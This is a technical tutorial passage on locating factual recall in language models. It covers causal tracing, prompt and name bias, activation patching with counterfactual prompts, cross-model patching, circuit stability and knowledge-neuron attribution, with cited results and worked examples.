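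Prompt bias comes from the template. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid the subject, so that BERT saw, for example, only a blank followed by "was born in". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers correlated above 0.6 with its distribution for the full questions. They also built a dataset in which all the answers to a relation are equally common. The five most common correct answers covered under 8% of its questions, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 52%. BERT's accuracy was 16.5% on this dataset, compared with 30.4% on LAMA, where a few answers are very common. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, "X was born in" was more accurate than "X used to work in" (40% against 11%) because its default answers were closer to those in the dataset.

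These figures are for BERT, and name bias may be weaker in other settings. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found no systematic evidence of bias from real names when the prompt identifies the subject indirectly through context, though it tested only a limited set of common names.

### The original claim and its facts

Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that middle-layer MLPs recall a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt. They took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built to test model edits. Each of its 21,919 records has a subject, a relation, the true answer and a false one, usually with two paraphrases and ten prompts about other subjects with the same true answer.

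To find facts that GPT-2 XL knew, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" let the model continue a CounterFact prompt and kept the fact if the model named the correct answer before any other capitalized word. It then used all the text up to that answer as the prompt for tracing. The average probability of the correct answer was only 27.0% before any noise was added. This selection does not test how the model reached the correct answer.

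The model's own continuation can also reveal the answer. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) found a prompt ending in "professionally plays the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey" whoever the player is. Eight prompts contained "not", so the supposedly correct answer completed a false statement, for example that Louis Bonaparte's language was not French.

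Meng and colleagues themselves published some traces that did not fit the general pattern. In the trace for where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was the title "Madame". In another, GPT-2 XL's prediction that a person played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing", and no MLP activity within the person's name was decisive.

### Sorting predictions by how the model reached them

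Saynova and colleagues developed PrISM to test whether causal tracing gives the same result for recalled facts and guesses. The method applies three criteria to each prediction.

The first is fact completion. The prompt must state a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be the right type of answer, such as a place when the relation is birthplace, which excludes continuations such as "the". The second is confidence, measured by agreement across paraphrases. A prediction is confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and unconfident if it appears there for only one.

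The third criterion is that the prediction does not rely on heuristics, which are shortcuts based on part of the prompt. Three filters check whether the subject's name contains the answer, whether the name is associated with the answer, and whether the template favours the answer when a word such as "he" or "it" replaces the subject. Real subjects must also average more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, a sign that the model has probably memorized facts about them.

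The criteria define four scenarios. For the heuristic scenario, Saynova and colleagues used a name generator to invent people, towns, bands and companies, and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model cannot have memorized where a nonexistent person was born, so a confident answer must come from something other than recall. They built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because models differ in their knowledge and biases.

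| Scenario | How the prompts were chosen | Example from GPT-2 XL | Where restoring activations mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure subjects, with an answer that appeared for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct answer: Berlin) | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
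| Heuristics | Invented subjects, with a confident answer and one type of surface cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | No single position |
| Exact recall | Popular subjects, with a confident and correct answer and no cue detected | "Palermo is the capital of" → "Sicily" | Middle-layer MLPs, last token of the subject |

They also applied the third criterion to the 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They judged that the model may have used heuristics to answer 510 of them: 335 through prompt bias, 155 through name bias and 20 through both. They also counted 365 items that the model is unlikely to have memorized, because their subjects have few page views. The two groups share 172 items, and 478 items, about 40%, passed both checks. Some of those could still be guesses, because the set has only one prompt per fact and they could not measure agreement across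 paraphrases.

### What tracing finds in each scenario

For each scenario, Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect of the noise, so that predictions with high probabilities would not dominate the average:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of the predicted token in one of the three runs. A value of 0.5 means that restoring one activation recovered half of the probability lost to the noise.

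Only exact recall showed the clear peak in middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. Results from the two Llama models supported the same conclusions. This is good evidence that the original claim holds for recalled facts, and the lack of a peak in generic text strengthens it, since those predictions do not require a stored fact. A second experiment blocked attention from the last token to the subject. This lowered the probability of the prediction by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, but raised it for predictions based on prompt bias.

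They then traced a mixture of 330 recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The average again showed the published pattern, although 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that do not support it. A peak in the average therefore doesn't show that most of the prompts produce one. For example, if the effect at the middle layers were 0.30 for recalled facts and 0.05 for the other prompts, the average would be about 0.13, which would still stand out against an average of 0.05 elsewhere.

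Saynova and colleagues argue that an average over unsorted correct answers cannot rule out that earlier results came from such mixtures. They explicitly do not claim to have proved that those results did. The original localization may be right for recall, but the evidence for applying it to every correct completion is much weaker.

PrISM's sorting has weaknesses too. GPT-2 XL gave 8,352 confident answers about invented subjects for which exactly one type of filter found a cue, and 1,771 for which none did. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably by confusing them with the philosopher and the anthropologist who share their surnames. PrISM discards these cases, but similar cues could go undetected among real subjects. One of its exact-recall examples is that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, where Ong is a common surname. The filters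 can also misclassify memorized facts, because they detect only that a shortcut is available. A model may have memorized someone's birthplace even if the name suggests it.

The scenarios also differ in ways that could affect the traces separately from recall. The heuristic prompts have unfamiliar invented names, the generic ones have different sentence structures, and the mix of relations varies. A small classifier given only the tracing results identified the scenario 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it may have picked up some of these differences. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but covers only 191 facts, so the 1,000 traces are far from independent. The main results come from high-probability predictions. Among low-probability ones, the last token of the prompt mattered more.

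### Popularity, association and newer models

The use of page views comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which treats them as a proxy for how often people discuss an entity on the web. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 models assign to each entity's name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are therefore a reasonable guide to how familiar a name is, but a model can assign a name high probability and still fail to recall a particular fact about the entity.

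Page views are a worse guide to what the newest models have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen to be hard to guess. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. In such a model, a fact with few page views is probably stored but harder to retrieve, so a cutoff of 1,000 views would wrongly class many stored facts as not memorized.

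Calderon and colleagues also use a stricter test of knowledge. The model answers four questions about a fact, two in each direction, eight times each, and must get every question right in more than half of the responses that can be graded. Requiring the reverse questions may be too strict for localization, because a model can recall the city from the landmark without recalling the landmark from the city. Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores the two directions separately.

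Popular subjects bring another problem, which paraphrases and name filters don't address. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such errors in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B by blocking attention from the subject and measuring how much the output changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 1,406 such answers out of 8,787 wrong ones. Interventions on the subject's activations and on the last token gave nearly the same pattern for these errors as for correct answers. Internal activity that depends strongly on the subject can therefore reflect an association with the subject, whether or not that association fits the relation in the prompt.

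Some recent tracing studies still select facts mainly by whether the model gets them right. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. They used 100 CounterFact sentences that the model completed correctly, but did not screen for name or prompt bias. In the Qwen-based models, early attention layers mattered more than MLPs at the last subject token, unlike in the GPT models. The researchers suggest that this difference comes from the models' architecture, and it may, but the models may also differ in how many of the facts they recall rather than guess.

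*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traces models that send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. It requires single-token answers and a sufficient gap between the clean and noised runs. Its example prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the answer. PrISM's simplest filter would remove this prompt because the answer is in the subject's name.

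### A screening procedure

A researcher can screen facts with ordinary model outputs before starting any tracing. For Astrid Lindgren's country of birth, the steps are:

1. Ask for the fact in at least five wordings, and keep it only if the model gives the correct answer consistently. PrISM accepts any answer in the top three, but requiring the top answer is safer if the claim is about what the model actually says.
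2. Replace Lindgren with several invented people whose names sound equally Swedish, keeping the template and the number of tokens fixed. Check that none of them exists.
3. Remove the subject by using "She was born in". This shows how likely "Sweden" is from the template alone.
4. Look for cues in the name. Delete facts whose answer appears in the subject, then have the model complete "Astrid is a common name in the following country:" and do the same for "Lindgren".

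For the second and third steps, it's better to compare probabilities than to reject every answer that also ranks highly without the subject. Otherwise the screen would remove many people who really were born in London, simply because "London" is a common completion. A suitable score is

$$\Delta_b = \log P(o \mid s,t) - \log P(o \mid b,t)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $s$ the real subject, $t$ the template and $b$ the invented or neutral subject. Suppose "Sweden" has a probability of 0.60 after Lindgren's name, 0.50 on average after the invented Swedish names and 0.01 after "She". The score is 4.1 against the neutral subject but only 0.2 against the invented ones, so the sound of the name could account for nearly all of the answer. Facts that go against the name, such as Daniel Ceccaldi's native language, are especially useful because a guess from the name would be wrong.

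The results of Cheang and colleagues suggest adding a question about another relation. Lindgren was born in Vimmerby and died in Stockholm. If the model answers "Stockholm" when asked where she was born and where she died, it is probably using a general association between her and the city. Asking for cities also avoids the problem that "Sweden" is the right answer to many questions about her.

The researcher should set the screening thresholds before looking at any traces, then trace both the facts that pass the screen and those that fail it, using the same relations and templates for each group. If the middle-layer peak is equally strong in both groups, either the peak is not specific to recall or the screen has failed to separate recalled facts from guesses.

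## Building the counterfactual prompt for activation patching

Once a fact has passed this screening, the researcher can trace it through the model with activation patching. The result depends as much on the second prompt as on the first.

### The procedure

Researchers call the prompt with the answer of interest the clean prompt and its partner the corrupted prompt. Here the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the corrupted (counterfactual) prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of". The steps are:

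1. Choose a pair of prompts that differ only in the subject. The model should answer both correctly, and the answers should start with different tokens.
2. Check that the two prompts line up token by token, and choose another landmark if they don't.
3. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations from each run.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run, such as the output of the layer 15 MLP at the last subject token. The model recomputes everything that depends on it.
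5. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" toward "Rome".
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component and position of interest, then repeat the whole procedure for many pairs.

The usual measure in step 5 is the logit difference, the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris})$$

The normalized effect expresses the change as a fraction of the gap between the two original runs:

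$$E = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference for "Rome". The numbers in this example are invented:

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
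| Clean | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 13 | −4 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with MLP A patched | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, with head B patched | 11 | 15 | −4 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head C patched | 8.5 | 13.4 | −4.9 | −0.1 |

For MLP A, the effect is (0.5 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.5. Head B raises the scores of both cities by the same amount, so it has no effect on the choice between them, although it would probably make "Rome" more likely and words that aren't cities less likely. Head C has a negative effect because its clean activation pushes the model further toward "Paris".

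Effects can add up to more than 1, since one component may pass on what another has computed, so an effect of 0.5 doesn't mean that MLP A holds half of the fact. Some high scores are also guaranteed. Copying the whole residual stream at the subject's tokens before the first layer is equivalent to typing "Colosseum" in place of "Louvre", and copying it at the last token after the last layer transfers the finished answer. The informative results come from the layers and positions in between.

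When combining pairs, averaging the logit differences before dividing is safer than averaging each pair's ratio. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, that pair's denominator is close to zero and its ratio can dominate the average.

The researcher can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. Restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer, while corrupting it in the clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests may give different results. For example, if two heads both supply the information that leads to "Rome", restoring either one may help, but corrupting either one may do little because the other still supplies that information. Some studies patch just one direction within an activation, which is more precise but can produce illusory effects.

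### Noise, swaps and random draws

Three common ways to corrupt a prompt are adding noise, swapping, and resampling. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise for causal tracing. Swapping replaces the subject with a similar one, as in the Louvre prompt. Resampling draws another input at random from the same task, so the Colosseum might be paired with Big Ben in one trial and the Brandenburg Gate in the next. Resampling gives less control over what changes in any one pair, but the average depends less on the quirks of a single partner.

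In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of noise and swapping. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they built 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, then restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, in line with the original claim about middle layers, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

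The other tasks also gave different results for the two methods:

| Task | Model | How noise and swapping differed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | They detected different sets of attention heads |
| Completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | They shared few heads, and swapping agreed better with earlier work |
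| Completing the documentation of a Python function | A four-layer model without MLPs | Both found the two main heads, but noise gave a less consistent picture of the rest |
| Addition and subtraction | GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | The MLP peak was up to four times sharper with swapping |

Noise doesn't always exaggerate a location's importance, since the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda argue that noise can disrupt the mechanism the researcher is trying to find, but they do not claim that the original noise results were illusory.

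Their best evidence comes from a task where the model names the recipient. GPT-2 small should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads, which largely determine which name the name movers copy. On clean prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the correct answer becomes "John", and the name movers attend to it in the same way. When noise corrupts the second "John" instead, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

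Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a normalized effect of 1.04 with swapping but only 0.49 with noise. In the noised run, the name movers were still receiving abnormal input from elsewhere. One early head helps the model detect the repeated name, but with noise it appeared to hurt the model's performance. That head reads the noised vectors almost directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared.

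Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre likewise leaves a famous building that has a location. Strong noise can remove the information that the subject is a building, a place or even a recognizable word. Restoring a middle-layer MLP may then raise the probability of "Rome" partly by restoring the information that the sentence is about a landmark. The Louvre run already contains that information, so patching there doesn't measure its effect. Part of the taller peak with noise could therefore be a real contribution to the answer that isn't specific to the Colosseum. Saynova and colleagues also used noise, so their experiments don't show how large the peak for recalled facts would be with swapped subjects.

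Some of the original peak came from restoring several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did for MLPs. Zhang and Nanda compared this with the summed effects of restoring each layer separately. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. The layers in a window may work together, or restoring all of them may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. Either way, the result supports a claim about the group of layers, not about the layer at its centre.

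The results also depend on the measure used. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability also makes harmful components hard to detect. In the recipient task, swapping lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.03 on average, so patching a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. For this reason, measuring probability revealed only one of the two heads known to hurt performance, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

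Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject and measuring the logit difference whenever possible, and using noise only when no similar subject has the right number of tokens. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only restored clean activations, so the size of the disagreement may differ in larger models or when patching in the opposite direction. Their recommendation rests on the more general point that a swapped prompt is an ordinary input for the model.

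The results also depend on which word is swapped. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers. When they replaced both names in the opening clause with random ones, five of six combinations of method and measure found all three name movers, but none found the S-inhibition heads. The first change traces information about which name is repeated and the second traces the names themselves, so neither experiment alone would have found the whole circuit.

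### Exchanging the subject and the relation separately

For a factual prompt, the corresponding choice is whether to change the subject or the relation. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared the two in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They treat recall as a function in which the relation specifies the operation, the subject is the input and the answer is the output. If this is right, swapping the subject's activations should leave the relation unaffected, and vice versa.

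The experiments first used noise to find where each kind of information mattered. Subject information was concentrated at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 14, and relation information at the relation's tokens in layers 0 to 10. Information about the answer was at the last token in layers 15 to 31. The experiments then exchanged these activations between prompts without adding noise.

Suppose the fact being tested is that Paris is the capital of France. To test the subject, the researcher takes the activation for "France" from a prompt such as "The currency of France is" and puts it into "The capital of Japan is". If the activation carries the identity of France, the model should answer "Paris". These prompts are well designed because they lead to "euro" and "Tokyo" on their own, so the model can't produce "Paris" just because the patch transferred an answer from the other run. To test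 the relation, the researcher takes the activation for "capital" from the Japan prompt and puts it into the France prompt, and the expected answer is again "Paris".

Wang and Xu counted an exchange as successful if the model gave the same prediction as it did when they changed the words in the text. The table shows the range across six relations (such as a landmark's country or a company's headquarters) and two word orders.

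| Exchanged activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Subject only | 92.4–97.3% |
| Relation only | 92.3–94.9% |
| Subject and relation together | 88.5–92.7% |
| Last token, in later layers | 99.1–100% |

The results show that activations for the subject and the relation can be recombined, but some rows are less informative than others. By the later layers, the last token usually carries the answer the model is about to give, so patching it there should succeed nearly 100% of the time. Swapping early activations at the subject's tokens is nearly the same as replacing the word itself, so it doesn't show that the model recalls the fact in those layers.

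The relation exchange is more informative when the prompt has the form "Given France, its capital is", because the relation comes after the subject and its activations could contain information about the country. If they contained much of it, moving them to another prompt would have carried over information about the wrong country. The exchange still succeeded 93.2–94.9% of the time.

A researcher could take a candidate layer's activation at the last token of "Colosseum" in "The main building material of the Colosseum is" and patch it in at the last token of "Louvre" in "The city of the Louvre is". The answer "Rome" would suggest that the activation carries the identity of the Colosseum. "Paris" would mean that the patch was too weak to change the answer, and "stone" would suggest that the activation carried the answer or relation from the building-material prompt. If both prompts asked for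 the city, "Rome" could mean either that the activation identified the Colosseum or that it already contained the answer.

Wang and Xu kept a fact if the model gave the correct answer in both word orders. Of the 836 facts about landmarks and their countries, 531 remained for Mistral and 547 for Llama. This filter is weaker than PrISM's and may have kept some facts for which the models guessed the answer from the landmark's name.

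### Using a second model instead of a second prompt

Even two well-matched prompts differ in more than the fact being studied. Cross-model patching avoids these differences by keeping the prompt the same and taking the activations from a different model.

Prakash and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 to study fine-tuning. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) used it in *Where Knowledge Collides* to study models that have learned two conflicting facts. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had a second biography with a different university or company. They trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and another copy without the conflicting versions. They then gave both copies the same prompt, such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and replaced activations in the conflicted model with those from the conflict-free one.

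In ordinary patching, the activations would have to come from a prompt about another person who attended the same university, so the patch would also carry differences in name and other details. The cross-model patch keeps the person and the wording fixed.

Pham and colleagues compared the two methods on cases in which the conflicted model gave the answer from the second biography. They counted a case as a success if patching attention outputs at the last token made the model switch to the answer from the first biography.

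| Model | Best single layer, other prompt | Best single layer, other model | Selected heads, other prompt | Selected heads, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.6% | 61.9% | 95.9% | 80.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 64.9% | 66.5% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 58.6% | 98.4% | 92.1% |

Cross-model patching was usually somewhat less successful at changing the answer, but this doesn't make it worse at localization, because a patch from another person's prompt can succeed just by transferring the name of the university. A cross-model patch can do that too, particularly near the end of the model. The best layers were among the last few, which is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the university and better evidence about where it selects between two competing answers.

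The cross-model method helps most with facts that have no suitable partner. Pham and colleagues could not easily find prompts for ordinary patching on a dataset of real-world conflicts, so they used only that method. Patching the best single layer changed the answer in 14.1% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model.

The method requires matched models instead of matched prompts. Both models must come from the same starting point, or a given neuron or direction may mean different things in each. They also differ in everything the additional training changed, not only in the fact under study. Pham and colleagues partly checked for this by training another conflict-free model with the same mix of people and organizations as the conflicted one, and the results were nearly identical. The method is much easier to use with invented facts. Studying a fact like the Colosseum's location would require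 a version of the model that had never learned it, which is hard to obtain when the fact appears throughout the original training data.

### How much the counterfactual changes the answer

Zhang and Nanda's results suggest that the circuit a researcher finds may depend partly on the chosen counterfactual. If noise and swapping find different heads for the same task, a researcher who tries only one could report components that the other would have missed. Two newer studies suggest that the underlying mechanism is often more stable than the list of components.

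*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compares four counterfactuals in ESM-3, a protein language model that learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as BERT fills in hidden words. Each protein in the task contains two copies of a segment, so the model can work out a hidden amino acid in one copy from the other copy. Each counterfactual disrupts this second copy, either by replacing its amino acids with biochemically similar ones, replacing half of them with dissimilar ones, shuffling their order, or hiding them all.

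To check that the damage was specific to the repeated segment, Pomerants and colleagues made the same changes to a segment the same distance away on the other side. This hurt the predictions much less, so the model was relying on the repeated segment and not just reacting to an unusual sequence. The same check would work for factual prompts. If changing an irrelevant word affects the answer as much as changing the landmark does, the counterfactual is too disruptive.

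For each counterfactual, Pomerants and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, and most of their components also appeared in the larger circuits from the other counterfactuals. Circuits found with one counterfactual performed comparably when tested with another. Shuffling also identified 83.29% of the important neurons found by substituting similar amino acids. The researchers conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's size more than the mechanism it reveals.

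This is good evidence that the method of disruption doesn't always matter much. But all four counterfactuals remove the same information, that the segment repeats. The result doesn't extend to counterfactuals that remove different information, such as translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian instead of changing the landmark. It may not extend to Gaussian noise either, which wasn't tested.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead varied the inputs and kept the type of counterfactual fixed. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) a sequence of random words that ended by repeating its opening. The model had to copy the word that had followed the opening the first time. In the corrupted prompt, random words replaced the repetition. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and extracted three circuits for each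 of these five conditions in each model, 75 in total.

The circuits looked different for common and rare words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism.

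Further tests gave little support for that conclusion. Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. The additions improved performance on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In every model except the smallest, using the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared connections alone lacked.

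Even repeating the search with the same band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions, yet each circuit worked about as well on the data used for another extraction as on its own data. The search seems to find one of several sets of connections that can do the same job.

A positive control makes this result more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and found that the same analysis detected the difference. The analysis could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences at the level of token positions or features within a component.

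They also found that one conclusion depended on the replacement value. When the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt, extra connections were slightly but significantly more useful for the band in which the search had found them. With zeros or average activations, this advantage was no longer significant. Zeros reduced the larger models' accuracy almost to chance, leaving little room to detect a difference, but averages preserved more of it. A small effect that appears with only one type of replacement is therefore weak evidence of specialization.

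Together, the studies suggest that researchers should be more skeptical of claims about individual components than of broad claims about how a model performs a task. Many localization claims are about individual components. A neuron or head may appear in one circuit but not another because the model can perform the task in several ways, so its absence from one circuit doesn't show that it plays no role.

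Claims about individual neurons are also less stable than claims about whole attention heads. Pomerants and colleagues looked for circuits in ESM-3 in five runs, each with a different sample of proteins. Of the 180 attention heads found in at least one run, 149 (83%) appeared in at least four. Of the 9,461 neurons found in at least one run, only 3,394 (36%) appeared in at least four.

A researcher can check the result by repeating the search with several swapped subjects and several samples of facts, and keeping the components that appear in most of the results. The researcher can then test each circuit with the counterfactuals used to find the others. If the circuits differ but each works with the others' counterfactuals, the disagreement probably reflects redundancy. If a circuit works only with its own counterfactual, the localization claim should be limited to that contrast.

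### Fixed counterfactuals in a shared benchmark

Localization methods are also hard to compare when their developers choose different counterfactuals, since a method may look better just because its pairs were easier. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, addresses this by assigning a fixed counterfactual to every input. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB.

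MIB covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks for finding circuits are the recipient task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It tests a model on a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on that task. Participants can develop methods on public data, but final scores come from a private test set. For the recipient task, the private set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

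To evaluate a circuit $C$, MIB replaces every activation outside it with the value from the counterfactual prompt and calculates its faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit, in which counterfactual values replace everything. This measure has the same form as the normalized effect of a single patch. MIB computes it for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. One summary score is the area between the resulting curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better.

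The results show that a circuit's score can depend heavily on the replacement values used to find it. One baseline uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. For the recipient task in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.03 with MIB's counterfactuals and 0.29 with average activations, while random circuits scored 0.75. Some of the counterfactuals' advantage may come from using the same kind of replacement to find the circuit and to evaluate it. For the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, the two scores were much closer, at 0.18 and 0.20.

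Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team noticed that some connections helped on certain samples of a task and hurt on others. It resampled the training data, removed the connections whose effect changed sign, and selected among the rest more carefully. This method matched or beat the strongest baselines in many cases, scoring 0.02 on the recipient task in GPT-2 small. It did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 while the baselines scored 0.09 to 0.16. Another team's method, which traces complete paths through the model, scored 0.02 on the recipient task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. The counterfactuals were fixed, so the choice of pairs cannot explain these gaps.

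Using the same pairs for every method makes scores comparable, but it doesn't establish that each pair isolates the right information. If a counterfactual changes both the subject and the wording, the same confound affects every method in the benchmark, and a circuit can score well by including components that respond to the wording. Pomerants and colleagues tested whether a circuit would remain faithful with another reasonable counterfactual, but MIB doesn't.

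None of MIB's circuit tasks tests recall of a simple fact, such as which city a landmark is in. A separate part of the benchmark includes prompts about the country, continent and language of cities, but it evaluates methods for isolating a variable within activations. A researcher studying a model's knowledge of the Colosseum must therefore build and justify new prompt pairs. The researcher can easily adopt MIB's practice of fixing the pairs in advance and reserving unseen names for the final test, which makes it harder to choose, even unintentionally, the counterfactual that gives the clearest peak.

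## Finding neurons tied to a single fact

Patching tests one component or group at a time, but even a small model has tens of thousands of neurons, so researchers usually start by scoring all of them using gradients. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did this with BERT to find neurons that express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They called these knowledge neurons. They used paraphrases to remove neurons that respond to wording, but didn't compare each fact with other facts in the same template. Later researchers used similar searches to find neurons for grammar, relations and individual people, so it is unclear how many of the original neurons were tied to single facts.

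### How the search works

The BERT model in this study has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. The prompt is a sentence with a blank for the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by the blank. Dai and colleagues score each neuron at the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

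Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is a fraction $\alpha$ of that value. The integral adds up the gradient as the activation rises from zero to normal. In practice, a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral.

If only this one neuron changes, as the formula implies, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. The score therefore measures a neuron's effect on one word in one prompt. It doesn't distinguish a neuron used to recall Ireland's capital from one that raises the probability of "Dublin" in any sentence about Ireland.

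Dai and colleagues expected some high-scoring neurons to respond to grammar or vocabulary, so they added a refining step:

1. Write several varied prompts for the same fact.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass in more than a set share of the prompts. This share starts at 70% and moves up or down in steps of 5 points for each relation, until facts have between two and five neurons on average.

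The method assumes that prompts for one fact share the neurons that express it, so filtering for shared neurons removes those tied to a particular wording. The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written paraphrases. The 34 relations had an average of 8.63 templates each, which produced 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. The baseline followed the same procedure but ranked neurons by activation instead of attribution score.

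| Measure | Attribution | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common between two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common between two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability with the neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability with their activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

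The probability changes are relative, so a 29.03% fall would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers.
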